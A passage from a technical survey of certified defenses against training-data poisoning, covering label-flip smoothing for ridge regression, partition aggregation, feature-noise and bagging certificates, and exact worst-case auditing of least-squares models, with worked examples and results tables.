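A direct count can certify more flips from the same vote share than the coin comparison, which loses information. The method counts how many of the r labels that the attacker changed match the attacker's version after the noise. Each matches with probability q under μ and 1 − q under ρ. The most fragile function with a given vote share outputs the losing class on the noisy label sets with the most matches, because an attack increases their probability the most. The prediction is safe if this function outputs the losing class with probability less than half under ρ.

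With q = 0.3, p = 0.99 and r = 7, label sets with six or seven matches have a total probability of 0.4% under μ but 33% under ρ. The fragile function's remaining 0.6% under μ covers about a quarter of the label sets with five matches, which adds 8% under ρ. The total of 41% is below half, so the prediction survives seven flips. For eight flips, the total is 51%, so seven is the limit.

Rosenfeld and colleagues adapted this count from earlier work on discrete data and report that it certifies about twice as many flips for a given vote share. The factor of two appears when r is large. A collection of label sets with probability one half under ρ then has probability roughly e^(−KL) under μ, so any losing share below that is safe. The closed formula requires a losing share below about ¼e^(−2KL).

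Precomputing the counts can take a lot of computation, so Algorithm 1 uses the closed formula. Rose and Oprea obtain equally tight certificates from another family of divergences, but they estimate the vote shares with an ensemble of trained models. Ridge regression doesn't require the ensemble, because the tight count can be computed from just a lower limit on p, which the Chernoff bound provides.

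There is also a cheap improvement between the two. Rose and Oprea list the Rényi divergences of label-flip noise, a family that includes KL as one member. Repeating the coin argument with the Rényi divergence of order 2 gives

r = −log(4p(1 − p)) / log((1 − 3q(1 − q))/(q(1 − q))), rounded down.

The table compares the three for q = 0.3.

| Winner's share p | Flips from the KL formula | Flips from order 2 | Flips from the tight count |
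|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 − 10⁻⁶ | 18 | 21 | 33 |

The gain from order 2 is larger when there is little noise. At q = 0.0001 it almost doubles the number of certified flips.

All three use only the vote share, so they must hold for every function with that share, however fragile. In the example with 1,000 labels, the KL formula certifies 82 flips, but it takes more than 400 to push the ordinary average below 1/2. The output of Algorithm 1 also survives 400 flips, which lower the expected number of 1s by 0.4 each, from 660 to 500. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) criticise smoothing certificates for this reason and instead use a model's internal weights to calculate how many flips it can survive.

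### More than two classes

With K classes, least squares fits one set of weights per class to labels that are 1 for that class and 0 for the others, and predicts the class with the highest score. The noise changes a label with probability q, choosing evenly among the other K − 1 classes. At a label that the attacker changed, the two distributions disagree only about the old class and the new one, which have probabilities 1 − q and q/(K − 1) in opposite order. The divergence becomes

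KL = r(1 − Kq/(K − 1)) log((1 − q)(K − 1)/q),

and the certificate is again −log(4p(1 − p)) divided by twice the divergence per flip. For the same q, the noise hides a flip less well when there are many classes, because any particular wrong label is less likely to appear by chance. With q = 0.1 and p = 1 − 10⁻⁶, the formula certifies three flips for two classes but only one for ten.

With more than two classes, the Chernoff bound compares two at a time. The difference between their scores is again a weighted sum of independent terms, each a weight αᵢ times +1, 0 or −1. Rosenfeld and colleagues run Newton's method for every pair and choose the class that does best against its strongest rival. A limit for one rival shows only that the class usually scores higher than that rival. Adding the limits for all K − 1 rivals bounds the total share of votes that go to other classes. For ten classes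 with q = 0.1, this reduces the certified number of flips by less than a third of one flip.

### How much noise to add

At a fixed vote share, more noise certifies more flips. A share of 0.99 certifies no flips at q = 0.1, 4 at q = 0.3 and 19 at q = 0.4. But noise also makes the vote closer. For the 1,000-label example, the KL formula gives the following results.

| q | Expected number of 1s | Limit on the losing share | Flips certified |
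|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 580 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 72 |
| 0.3 | 660 | 10⁻²⁵ | 82 |
| 0.1 | 820 | 10⁻¹⁵⁸ | 103 |
| 0.01 | 892 | 10⁻⁵³⁴ | 136 |

Here the vote share matters more, so less noise is better. As q approaches zero, the number of certified flips approaches 200, half of what the model can actually survive. Very small values of q are hard to use in practice, though. Rosenfeld and colleagues needed high-precision arithmetic to compute their bounds, and found that the optimisation quickly required too much computation below q = 10⁻⁴.

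In their experiments, though, the effect of noise depended on the dataset. In telling handwritten 1s from 7s, more noise lowered accuracy from the start, but certified accuracy fell more slowly as the number of flips grew. On the Dogfish photographs and on CIFAR-10, less noise gave better certificates. The researchers suggest using less noise for a model whose predictions change after few flips.

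Strong noise can produce a kind of robustness that is worth little. The average noisy score is

q × (sum of all αᵢ) + (1 − 2q) × αᵀy.

As q approaches 1/2, the part that contains the labels vanishes and the vote depends only on the features. In the seven-point example, the model trained on the given labels predicts class 1. At q = 1/2, all 128 possible label sets are equally likely, and 70 of them give class 0, so class 0 wins the vote. No attack on the labels could change that prediction, but only because it does not depend on them.

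Rose and Oprea's method also trains each model on a random sample of the data, and adding label noise to it improved their certificates only on tasks with two classes. They explain that label noise does more harm than pixel noise because an image still holds plenty of information after each pixel is altered a little, whereas the label is the learner's only information about the right answer.

### What must not depend on the labels

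The Chernoff bound treats α as fixed while the labels vary, so the features must not depend on the labels under attack. Rosenfeld and colleagues warn that learning features from poisoned labels could degrade performance. Doing so would also invalidate the proof, because flipping a label would change X, and with it every weight in α.

Their experiments avoid this. For the digits 1 and 7, they learned the features from the other eight digits. For the dogs and fish, they trained a network on ImageNet without any pictures of either. For CIFAR-10, they used self-supervised learning, which ignores labels, so an attacker who can change only labels cannot affect the features. Features learned from another labelled dataset are safe only if nobody has tampered with that dataset.

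The ridge penalty λ is a less obvious route from the labels to α. For their experiments, Rosenfeld and colleagues set

λ = (1 + q) × σ̂²d/(2n) × κ(XᵀX),

where d is the number of features and κ, the condition number, measures how unevenly the data spreads across directions. The noise estimate σ̂² is the squared length of the ordinary least-squares residual, y − Xβ̂, divided by n − d. Since this residual depends on the labels, so do λ and α.

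Algorithm 1 takes λ as given, and the paper does not discuss the dependence. Rosenfeld and colleagues do not appear to have published code that shows how they handled it. The problem described next is therefore inferred from their formula and proof, not taken from a published criticism.

If the defender computes λ once from the labels received, the proof shows only that the clean labels would have led to the same prediction with that λ. But the clean labels would have produced a different λ, so the certificate does not compare the prediction with the one the defender would have made without the attack. These two predictions can differ because λ shrinks every score towards zero while the threshold stays at 1/2. In the seven-point example, the score is 128/(70 + λ), which falls below 1/2 once λ exceeds 186, even if no label changes. Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that the penalty made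 a large difference to their certificates for the digits 1 and 7.

Recomputing λ for every noisy label set would restore the general argument, since smoothing works for any function of the labels. But the score would no longer be a weighted sum with fixed weights, so the Chernoff bound would not apply and the defender would have to go back to sampling.

The simplest fix is to choose λ in advance or from trusted data. Mohgaonkar and colleagues treat λ as fixed in their certificates for kernel ridge regression, a version of ridge regression that compares data points through a similarity function. They also prove that an SVM gives every training point the same weight, whatever the labels, if the penalty for training errors is small enough. Normally, these weights depend on the labels.

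A defender could instead keep the formula for λ and check every value an attacker could cause. Flipping r labels moves the label vector by a distance of √r, and the residual is a projection of that vector, so its length changes by at most √r. With 10,000 labels and a mean squared residual of 0.04, the residual's length is 20. An attacker who flips 100 labels can't move it outside the range from 10 to 30, so λ stays between 0.25 and 2.25 times its computed value. If Algorithm 1 predicts the same class and certifies at least 100 flips for every λ in this range, the guarantee covers the whole procedure, including the choice of λ. The noise level q needs similar care if the defender tunes it on the training labels.

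## How large are the label-flip guarantees in practice?

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested their certificate on five datasets. On two two-class image tasks, more than half of the test predictions are correct and certified against an attacker who flips 5% of the training labels. On film reviews and ten-class image tasks, certified accuracy falls below half before the attacker has flipped 1% of the labels.

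### Features and certified accuracy

The table lists each dataset's features, which do not depend on the labels under attack. It uses the noise level q that gave the highest certified accuracy at both attack sizes shown.

| Dataset | Training points | Features | q | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 50, from a network trained on the other eight digits | 0.3 | 89% at 100 flips, 75% at 500 |
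| MNIST, all ten digits | 60,000 | 30, from a decomposition of the pixels | 0.0125 | 52% at 100 flips, 43% at 200 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 128, from SimCLR, a self-supervised method | 0.012 | 62% at 100 flips, 45% at 200 |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | from an ImageNet network trained without dogs or fish | 0.0001 | 81% at 25 flips, 52% at 100 |
| IMDB | 25,000 | average of the word vectors in each review | 0.01 | 54% at 100 flips, 48% at 200 |

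On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy stays at 50% up to 175 label flips. The paper's text gives q = 0.12 for this result, but its table is consistent only with q = 0.012.

Poor features largely explain the weak result on all ten digits. There were no other digits to learn features from, so the features came from a simple decomposition of the pixels. Even without an attack, the classifier got fewer than 60% of the test images right.

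The IMDB figures may be less precise than they look. Every certified accuracy published for q = 0.01 is a multiple of 1/102, which suggests that the researchers used only 102 of the 25,000 test reviews. A sample that small would give a sampling error of about 5 percentage points. The high-precision arithmetic needed at low noise levels may have made a full test too slow.

A classifier that always gives the same answer is a useful baseline, since no label flip can affect it. With two equally common classes, it has a certified accuracy of 50% against any attack. On MNIST-1-7 with q = 0.3, the smoothed model's certified accuracy falls below this baseline between 1,000 and 1,500 flips. On IMDB, it falls below before 200 flips.

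### Comparison with an undefended network

Rosenfeld and colleagues also attacked ordinary neural networks, retraining only the last layer. For each test image, they ranked the training labels by their estimated influence on the network's prediction and flipped them one at a time until the prediction changed. On MNIST-1-7, they also tried flipping the labels of the most similar training images first.

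| Flips on MNIST-1-7 | Undefended network under attack | Certified, q = 0.3 | Certified, q = 0.475 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 94% | 73% |
| 100 | 92% | 89% | 71% |
| 500 | 47% | 75% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 57% | 67% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 41% | 64% |

A stronger attack could only lower the network's figures, but no attack of the given size can push the smoothed model below its certified accuracy. The smoothed model is therefore certain to do better in the worst case at 500 flips. At 100 flips, it is unclear which model would do better, because the network's worst-case accuracy could be anywhere below 92%.

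The contrast is sharper on Dogfish. Ten flips reduced the network's accuracy to 29%, and 23 defeated it on more than 99% of the test images. With q = 0.0001, the smoothed model has a certified accuracy of 81.3% at 23 flips, and an attacker would need more than 100 flips to bring it below 50%.

This protection lowers accuracy when there is no poisoning. The smoothed model classifies 94.5% of the MNIST-1-7 test images correctly, compared with 99.1% for the undefended network. Much of the loss seems to come from the ridge penalty. Without the penalty, accuracy was almost 100%, but the guarantee covered far fewer flips.

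The researchers also attacked the smoothed model to see how much the certificate underestimates its robustness. For each test image, they flipped the training labels whose weights αᵢ would move the score furthest towards the wrong class. On MNIST-1-7, accuracy under this attack was less than 10 percentage points above the certified accuracy, and the gap was smaller at lower noise levels. But a 10-point gap can still correspond to nearly 300 flips, because certified accuracy at q = 0.3 falls by about 3.5 points per 100 flips between 500 and 1,000 flips.

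A gap of less than 10 points also suggests that the experiments used the tight count instead of the closed formula. The divergence argument for Algorithm 1 implies that its prediction stays the same under at least twice as many flips as the closed formula certifies. If the 75% certified at 500 flips came from that formula, at least 75% of the predictions would still be correct after 1,000 flips. The certified figure at 1,000 flips is 57%, so the gap would be at least 17 points.

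### Why harder datasets need less noise

Label noise helps only if models trained on different noisy labels still mostly agree. MNIST-1-7 has 13,007 labels and only 50 features, so random errors largely cancel out and a model can find the right boundary even when 30% of its labels are wrong. On CIFAR-10, a few flips are enough to change many predictions, and Rosenfeld and colleagues found that strong noise reduced accuracy almost to chance, which left no margin to certify.

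On CIFAR-10, raising q from 0.012 to 0.1 lowers certified accuracy by 1 point at one flip and by 15 points at 200 flips. With weaker noise, the same class usually still wins the vote, but by a smaller margin.

At the lowest noise levels, the vote is almost the same as a single model's prediction. With q = 0.0001 and Dogfish's 1,800 labels, the noise flips 0.18 labels on average, and 84% of the noisy label sets are identical to the original. The certificate depends on how unlikely the noise is to overturn the prediction. If overturning it takes many flips, the noise will very rarely make enough of them at once, so the losing share of the vote is tiny. To certify 100 flips at this noise level, the closed formula requires a losing share below about 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

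A noise level of q = 0.475 gives the highest certified accuracy on MNIST-1-7 for 1,000 label flips or more. But with this much noise, the model learns little from its labels, and its certified accuracy is only 73% even at one flip.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k parts instead of adding noise to it, trains a separate model on each, and predicts the class with the most votes. Against label flips, it assigns points to parts by their features alone, so each flip affects one part and changes at most one vote. A changed vote can reduce the winner's lead by two. If 700 of 1,000 models vote for the winner and 200 for the runner-up, the lead is 500 and the prediction survives 250 flips, or 249 if a tie would go to the runner-up. This guarantee holds with certainty for any deterministic training procedure,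 including one for deep networks.

Against label flips, all the models can share features learned from the whole dataset without labels. For MNIST, Levine and Feizi took these features from a network trained to recognise how an image has been rotated. For CIFAR-10, they used SimCLR features and trained 1,000 linear classifiers on 50 labels each. The last column of the table gives the largest attack at which certified accuracy is still 50%.

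| Dataset | Method | Models trained | Ordinary accuracy | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rosenfeld and colleagues | 1 | below 60% | below 200 |
| MNIST | Levine and Feizi | 3,000 | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rosenfeld and colleagues | 1 | at least 71.8% | 175 |
| CIFAR-10 | Levine and Feizi | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

The table probably overstates the advantage of voting. On MNIST, the two methods used very different features. On CIFAR-10, both teams used SimCLR, but Rosenfeld and colleagues compressed its output to 128 features. Their lower ordinary accuracy suggests that they started from a weaker classifier. A fair comparison would use the same features for both methods.

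Voting also takes more computing than the method of Rosenfeld and colleagues, which trains only one model. At the reported training times, the 3,000 MNIST models take about 8 hours to train on one graphics processor and the 1,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers about 5.5 hours, not counting the time to learn the features. The models can train in parallel, but each prediction requires running all of them.

With k models, no prediction can be certified against more than k/2 label flips. On CIFAR-10 with 50 models, half of the test images reach the maximum of 25 flips. Using 1,000 models raises the limit to 500, but each model has fewer labels to learn from, and the average accuracy of a single model falls from 89% to 76%. Certified accuracy with 1,000 models drops to 50% at 392 flips.

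### Attacks that change more than labels

The voting method also works against an attacker who adds or deletes whole training points. Replacing a point counts as two changes, one deletion and one addition. Against this attacker, the models cannot share features learned from the whole dataset, because those could have been poisoned too. On CIFAR-10, the best result at 50% certified accuracy falls from 392 flips to nine additions or deletions. On MNIST, where a network can learn a lot from 20 images, it falls only from 645 to 509. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors, provided that the trigger alone cannot cause a model trained on clean data to misclassify an input.

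*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantees for voting by using each training point in several models according to a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs n clean points to make an accurate prediction, a dataset of N points can tolerate poison only in proportion to N/n. If this is true, voting among models that learn from as little data as possible is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. However, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) argues that existing voting methods are poorly suited to models that generate text one token at a time.

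### An extreme case on MNIST-1-7

Levine and Feizi obtained a much larger guarantee on MNIST-1-7 by giving each model a single label. They first divided the images into two clusters without using labels. Each label counts as one vote on which cluster contains the 1s. About 550 of the 13,007 labels count towards the wrong answer, so no prediction changes with up to 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of the training set. Accuracy stays at 95.5% over that range, slightly above the 94.5% that the smoothed ridge model achieves without an attack.

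Images of 1s and 7s fall naturally into two groups, so a method needs the labels only to identify which group is which digit. A large certificate on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that the method would do well on data whose classes are harder to separate.

### Noise on the features

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, apply smoothing to training features to defend against backdoors. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every training input, train a model on each noisy dataset and let the models vote. Suppose the winner's share of the vote is at least p_A and the runner-up's is at most p_B. If the attacker has changed training input i by δᵢ, the prediction stays the same as long as

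√(Σ‖δᵢ‖²) < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The limit applies to the changes to all the training inputs together. Weber and colleagues used σ = 0.5 and 1,000 models for MNIST. Even if all 1,000 models agree, they establish only that p_A is above about 99.3%, at an error rate of 0.1%. The limit is then about 1.23. An attacker who adds a pattern of size 0.1 to each image reaches it after about 150 images. Because the sizes combine as a sum of squares, doubling the size of the pattern cuts the number of images to a quarter.

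The certificate guarantees that an input carrying the trigger gets the same prediction as it would if the training features had been clean. The trigger may still affect that prediction. The guarantee also compares models trained on the same labels, including any flipped ones, so Weber and colleagues warn that label-flipping attacks may still succeed.

For neural networks, the guarantee has a small chance of being false because it relies on sampling. For k-nearest-neighbour classifiers, which use the most common label among the k most similar training points, Weber and colleagues showed how to calculate the guarantee exactly, without sampling. They did not derive an exact calculation for linear models, but suggested extending the approach to other classifiers in future work.

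Certified accuracy was measured only on test inputs for which the backdoor had fooled an undefended model. For neural networks, it was 23% to 24% on MNIST, about 24% on CIFAR-10 and 9% to 16% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Ordinary accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, pretrained networks were fine-tuned on only 0.1% of the training data, or 50 to 60 images.

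Another early paper, *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), adds noise to the training features, the labels and the test input together. It also uses a sample of trained models in its tests on MNIST-1-7.

### Random subsets

Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the training data and combines their votes. A poisoned point can affect only the models whose samples include it, so small samples limit the attacker's influence. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) uses this to derive a certificate against general poisoning that holds for any type of model. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) claims tighter bounds and covers sampling with replacement, sampling without replacement, and including each point independently with a fixed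 probability.

These guarantees are probabilistic because the defender estimates the vote from a limited number of random samples. Levine and Feizi calculate that, with 60,000 training points, 50 labels per model and 200 flips, an attacker affects 15.4% of models trained on random subsets and at most 16.7% of models trained on separate parts of the data. Either way, the prediction is safe if the winner's lead is more than twice the affected share. Training on separate parts therefore requires only a slightly larger lead, and its guarantee is certain.

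Rose and Oprea combine random subsets with noise on the features and labels, and allow the attacker to change the test input. They tested backdoors on MNIST-1-7, limiting the attacker to changes of size 1 per image. RAB certified nothing once the attacker could poison more than 0.5% of the training set, while the combined method still had a certified accuracy above 45% at 2%. RAB trains every model on all the poisoned images, whereas the combined method trains each model on a small random sample that is likely to contain only a few of them.

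The benefit of feature noise shrinks quickly as the permitted changes grow. On MNIST, bagging combined with feature noise certifies against many more poisoned images than plain bagging when each change is at most size 1. At size 2 it is barely better, and plain bagging's guarantee holds for changes of any size. When the attacker could change both features and labels on MNIST-1-7, adding strong noise to both extended the certificates to 3.5% of the training set.

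The combined method still requires training thousands of models. Rose and Oprea suggest looking for closed-form solutions like the one for ridge regression. These are likely to be harder to find for feature noise, even with a linear model. The features enter a ridge prediction through the inverse of XᵀX + λI, so noise in them changes every weight αᵢ at once and the Chernoff calculation no longer applies.

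## When can the exact worst case be computed?

If the attacker can only flip labels and the model is ridge regression, a defender can find the exact worst case by sorting a list of numbers. If the attacker can add or remove training points, or if the labels affect the model in a more complicated way, finding the exact worst case usually takes much more computation. On large datasets, a defender may have to accept lower and upper bounds on the worst case instead.

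### Sorting the labels by their weight

Each label flip changes a ridge prediction αᵀy by an amount that doesn't depend on the other flips, so the worst r flips are the r that individually move the score furthest towards the other class.

Suppose five training labels are all 1 and have weights 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The score is 1.00 and the threshold is 0.5. Flipping the label with the largest weight leaves 0.70, so no single flip changes the prediction. Flipping the two labels with the largest weights leaves 0.45, which does change it.

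*Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) extends this calculation to labels that can change by different amounts. The defender sets a limit k on the number of wrong labels and an interval of possible changes for each label. A label's potential impact is its weight times the most harmful change in its interval. Adding the k largest impacts in each direction to the original prediction gives its exact range. For example, labels 3 and 4 with weights −1 and 2 give a prediction of 5. If one label may be wrong by up to 1, the prediction can range from 3 to 7.

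The defender can set the intervals to reflect what it knows about the errors. An employer that suspects it has underpaid women by up to $2,000 can allow changes of 0 to $2,000 for women's salaries and none for men's. In one of the paper's examples, raising a single recorded salary by $10,000 moves the prediction for a new employee from $85,720 to $90,956.

With more than two classes, the defender can repeat the calculation for each rival class, because the difference between two class scores is also a weighted sum. The exact answer is the smallest number of flips that changes the prediction to any rival class.

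As with smoothing, the defender must not choose the ridge penalty λ from labels that the attacker can change. The calculation also assumes that training reaches the exact least-squares solution. Meyer and colleagues describe this as a major limitation, since many models are trained by gradient descent instead.

### How many predictions are stable?

The table shows the share of test predictions that no attack of the given size can change. For each dataset, the first row uses the most accurate model. The second row uses a larger ridge penalty, which lowers accuracy by up to 2 percentage points.

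| Dataset | Accuracy given up | 0.25% of labels flipped | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | none | 96.3% | 84.4% | 60.8% | 13.1% |
| MNIST-1-7 | 2 points | 99.2% | 96.9% | 94.1% | 87.0% |
| Income (Wisconsin residents) | none | 81.4% | 50.7% | 23.3% | 1.7% |
| Income (Wisconsin residents) | 2 points | 94.2% | 81.0% | 58.9% | 25.7% |
| COMPAS (criminal defendants) | none | 91.8% | 72.8% | 46.6% | 6.7% |
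| COMPAS (criminal defendants) | 2 points | 94.5% | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.3% |

Because the method is exact, every prediction it fails to certify is vulnerable, and the sorted list shows which flips would change it. With the most accurate Income model, 18.6% of the predictions can each be changed by flipping about 65 of the 26,153 labels. Meyer and colleagues suggest passing such cases to a person or another model.

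Stability also differed between racial groups. In the Wisconsin data, where only 2.6% of people are Black, predictions were much less stable for Black people than for White people. But group size does not fully explain such differences. Black defendants are the largest group in COMPAS, yet with 5% of labels flipped, only 1.3% of their predictions were stable, compared with 17.7% for White defendants.

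A certificate for least squares does not cover other learners, but an attack on least squares may still work against them. When Meyer and colleagues flipped at least 4% of the MNIST-1-7 labels to change a least-squares prediction, the same flips changed logistic regression's prediction more than 90% of the time.

### What smoothing adds

The exact calculation also works for the label-smoothing method of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because its average noisy score increases with a weighted sum of the labels. Sorting therefore gives the exact number of label flips that the smoothed prediction can withstand.

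In the five-label example, the weights add up to 1, so the smoothed prediction is identical to the ordinary one and withstands exactly one flip. Smoothing therefore cannot certify more than one flip here. With noise level q = 0.1, class 1 gets 98.6% of the vote over all 32 possible label sets. From that share, the closed formula certifies no flips, while the tight count certifies one, which matches the exact answer.

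Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked their smoothed model by flipping the most harmful labels first. With two classes and a fixed λ, this is the worst possible attack, so the accuracy they measured under it should be the exact certified accuracy.

Smoothing is still useful for learners whose predictions have no such formula, such as neural networks. For ridge regression, a larger penalty combined with the exact check seems better. When Meyer and colleagues gave up 2 points of accuracy, 76.2% of their MNIST-1-7 predictions were stable under 1,040 flips. Smoothing certified 57% to 67% under 1,000 flips, depending on the noise level. The comparison is imperfect because the smoothing figures count only correct predictions and come from features learned on other digits.

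### Limits on every weight at once

A defender with many test points can avoid a separate exact calculation for each. Each parameter of a least-squares model is a weighted sum of the training labels, so sorting gives its exact lower and upper limits. Meyer and colleagues compute these intervals once, then combine them with the features of any test point to bound its prediction. Certifying 10,000 Income predictions took 22 seconds this way, compared with 442.5 seconds for the exact method.

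The faster method certifies fewer predictions because its intervals allow two weights to reach their limits together, even when each limit requires a different set of label flips. The gap between the methods grows with the number of features. On synthetic data with 10% of labels flipped, the exact method certified 79.1% of predictions with three features and the interval method certified 60.2%. With five features, the figures were 74.7% and 31.7%. For the most accurate MNIST-1-7 model, the interval method certified no predictions.

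### How many observations must be dropped to reverse a coefficient?

Economists and political scientists often use least squares to find the sign of one coefficient, such as the effect of a job-training scheme on wages. A simple measure of stability is the smallest number of observations whose removal reverses that sign.

This number also provides a poisoning certificate. If an attacker added at most k points, removing them would restore the clean data. A defender who can prove that removing k or fewer points never reverses the sign therefore knows that the clean data would have given the same sign.

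Removals are harder to analyse than label flips because they change XᵀX, so the effect of removing one point depends on which others remain. For example, a line with an intercept fitted to the points (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, −1), (−1, −2) and two copies of (10, 4) has a slope of 0.43. No single removal makes the slope negative, but removing both copies of (10, 4) does, so the minimum is two removals.

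A greedy search, which at each step removes the point that lowers the slope most, never finds this answer. It leaves both copies in place because removing only one barely changes the slope. Instead it removes (−1, −2), (1, −1) and (0, 0), after which the slope is 0.27 and no further removal can make it negative.

If a greedy search changes the sign by removing some number of observations, that number is an upper limit on stability. A failed search doesn't rule out a set of removals that would change the sign. A certificate needs a lower limit, and checking every subset is impractical because there are more than 10²³ ways to remove ten observations from 1,000.

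### Provable limits on removals

*Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) gives efficient algorithms for regressions with many observations but few features. The algorithms estimate the smallest number of observations an auditor must remove to reverse a coefficient's sign, when the auditor may remove part of an observation. Allowing partial removal never increases this number, so a lower bound on it is also a lower bound on the number of whole observations.

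Having few features helps because of the form of the least-squares conditions. If observation i keeps a share wᵢ of its influence, the fitted coefficients β satisfy

Σ wᵢ xᵢ (yᵢ − ⟨xᵢ, β⟩) = 0.

For a given β whose coefficient of interest is zero, these equations are linear in the shares wᵢ, so a linear program can find the smallest total removal that produces this β. The auditor must still search over the other coefficients, which is feasible when there are only a few.

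Moitra and Rohatgi tested their algorithms on the Boston Housing dataset, a standard set of house prices. In some regressions, their estimate of stability was up to three times better than the greedy estimate. In others, they proved that removing more than half of the observations would not change the sign.

*Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) identifies special cases in which a greedy method is exact. One is a regression with a single yes-or-no treatment variable, where the coefficient is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes. Suppose the treated outcomes are 9, 5 and 4, and the untreated ones are 6, 5 and 1. The estimated effect is 6 − 4 = 2. The most harmful removals are the highest treated outcomes and the lowest untreated ones, so after sorting each group, the auditor only has to decide how many to remove from each.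 Removing either the 9 or the 1 leaves an effect of 0.5, and removing both gives −1, so reversing the effect's sign takes two removals. A similar method works for difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time.

For general regressions, Freund and Hopkins use mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, each observation has a variable that is 1 if the observation is kept and 0 if it is removed. The equations above multiply these variables by the unknown coefficients, which makes the program hard to solve. Freund and Hopkins tested their algorithms on Boston Housing and on data from recent economics and political science papers. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024) continue this work in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*.

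### A classifier that the attacker does not know

Gupta and colleagues consider an attacker who knows only that the victim uses a linear classifier. In this setting, the robustness of a test point is the smallest number of original labels that a linear classifier can get wrong while giving that point the attacker's chosen class. Flipping exactly those labels lets that classifier fit the whole dataset.

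They prove that finding this number is NP-complete by showing that a method for finding it could also solve vertex cover, a known hard problem. Vertex cover means choosing the fewest nodes in a network so that every link touches at least one of them. For a triangle, the answer is two nodes.

The proof turns a network with n nodes into a dataset with n + 1 features:

- each node becomes a training point with a 1 in its own feature and the label −1;
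- each link becomes a training point with a 1 in the features of its two nodes and in the last feature, and the label +1;
- the test point has a 1 only in the last feature, and the attacker wants the class −1.

A classifier without an intercept needs a negative weight on the last feature to give the test point class −1. It then gives a link its label, +1, only if at least one of the link's nodes has a positive weight. But it also assigns class +1 to any node with a positive weight, so the attacker must flip that node's label. Flipping a link's own label is never better than flipping the label of one of its nodes, so the minimum number of flips equals the minimum number of nodes needed to cover every link.

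The published proof sketch also allows an intercept b, which makes this step fail. With every weight at 5 and b = −10, nodes and the test point score −5 and links score +5, so the attacker needs no flips for any network. Adding many all-zero training points labelled +1 repairs the proof by forcing b to be at least 0.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest datasets, so ordinary ones may still be solvable quickly. Gupta and colleagues write the problem as a mixed-integer program with one yes-or-no variable per label, but can solve it directly only for small datasets.

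### Lower and upper limits on the number of flips

For larger datasets, Gupta and colleagues split the training points into parts, solve the program for each part and add up the answers. The total is a lower limit, because a classifier for the whole dataset cannot make fewer errors on a part than the best classifier for that part alone. But the limit can be very low. If a part has no more points than features, a linear classifier can usually fit all its labels, so the part adds nothing to the total.

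To find the upper limit, the researchers added many copies of the test point with the attacker's label to the training data and trained an ordinary classifier. If it gives the test point the attacker's label, the number of original labels it gets wrong is an upper limit. The table shows averages over the test points. For the last column, the researchers flipped the labels this classifier got wrong, retrained a classifier and checked whether it gave the test point the attacker's label.

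| Dataset | Training points | Lower limit | Upper limit | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
| Letters | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.2 | 55% |
| SST film reviews (word features) | 6,920 | 0.96 | 1,758 | 99% |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |

Computing the lower limit took less than four minutes per test point on average, and computing the upper limit took less than two. The gap between them is wide, but the lower limit is sometimes informative for individual points. On the census data, the lower limit was zero for most test points but above 500 for 5% of them.

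Even a high lower limit on robustness does not certify a particular trained model. Suppose 500 training points lie at x = 0.9 and 500 at x = 1.1, with 450 positive and 50 negative labels in each group. A linear classifier that puts x = 1 in the negative class must also put at least one whole group there. Making every label fit such a classifier takes at least 500 flips, 450 positive labels in one group and 50 negative labels in the other, so the robustness is 500. But least squares with an intercept predicts the average label at x = 1, and 401 flips are enough to make that average negative.

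The experiments also support this. On the film reviews, an earlier method, IP-RELABEL, which uses the victim's model and loss, needed 67 flips on average and succeeded 61% of the time. Much of the upper limit of 1,758 probably comes from labels that a linear classifier would get wrong even without an attack.

### Writing SVM training as a set of constraints

An SVM's score for a test point x is also a weighted sum of labels, Σ aᵢyᵢQ(xᵢ, x). The kernel Q measures how similar two inputs are, and for a linear SVM it is their inner product. Each weight aᵢ lies between 0 and a limit C, which sets how heavily the SVM penalises training errors. These weights can change when a label changes, unlike those in ridge regression.

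Suppose five training points all lie at x = 1 with label +1, and C = 0.25. An SVM without an intercept gives x = 1 a score of 1, so the five points' weights average 0.2. Flipping one label and retraining raises all five weights to 0.25 and lowers the score to 0.75. If the weights had stayed the same, the flip would have lowered the score to 0.6 on average.

If C is below 0.2 in this example, every weight equals C whatever the labels are, the case Mohgaonkar and colleagues identified. Sorting then gives the exact worst case, as it does for ridge regression.

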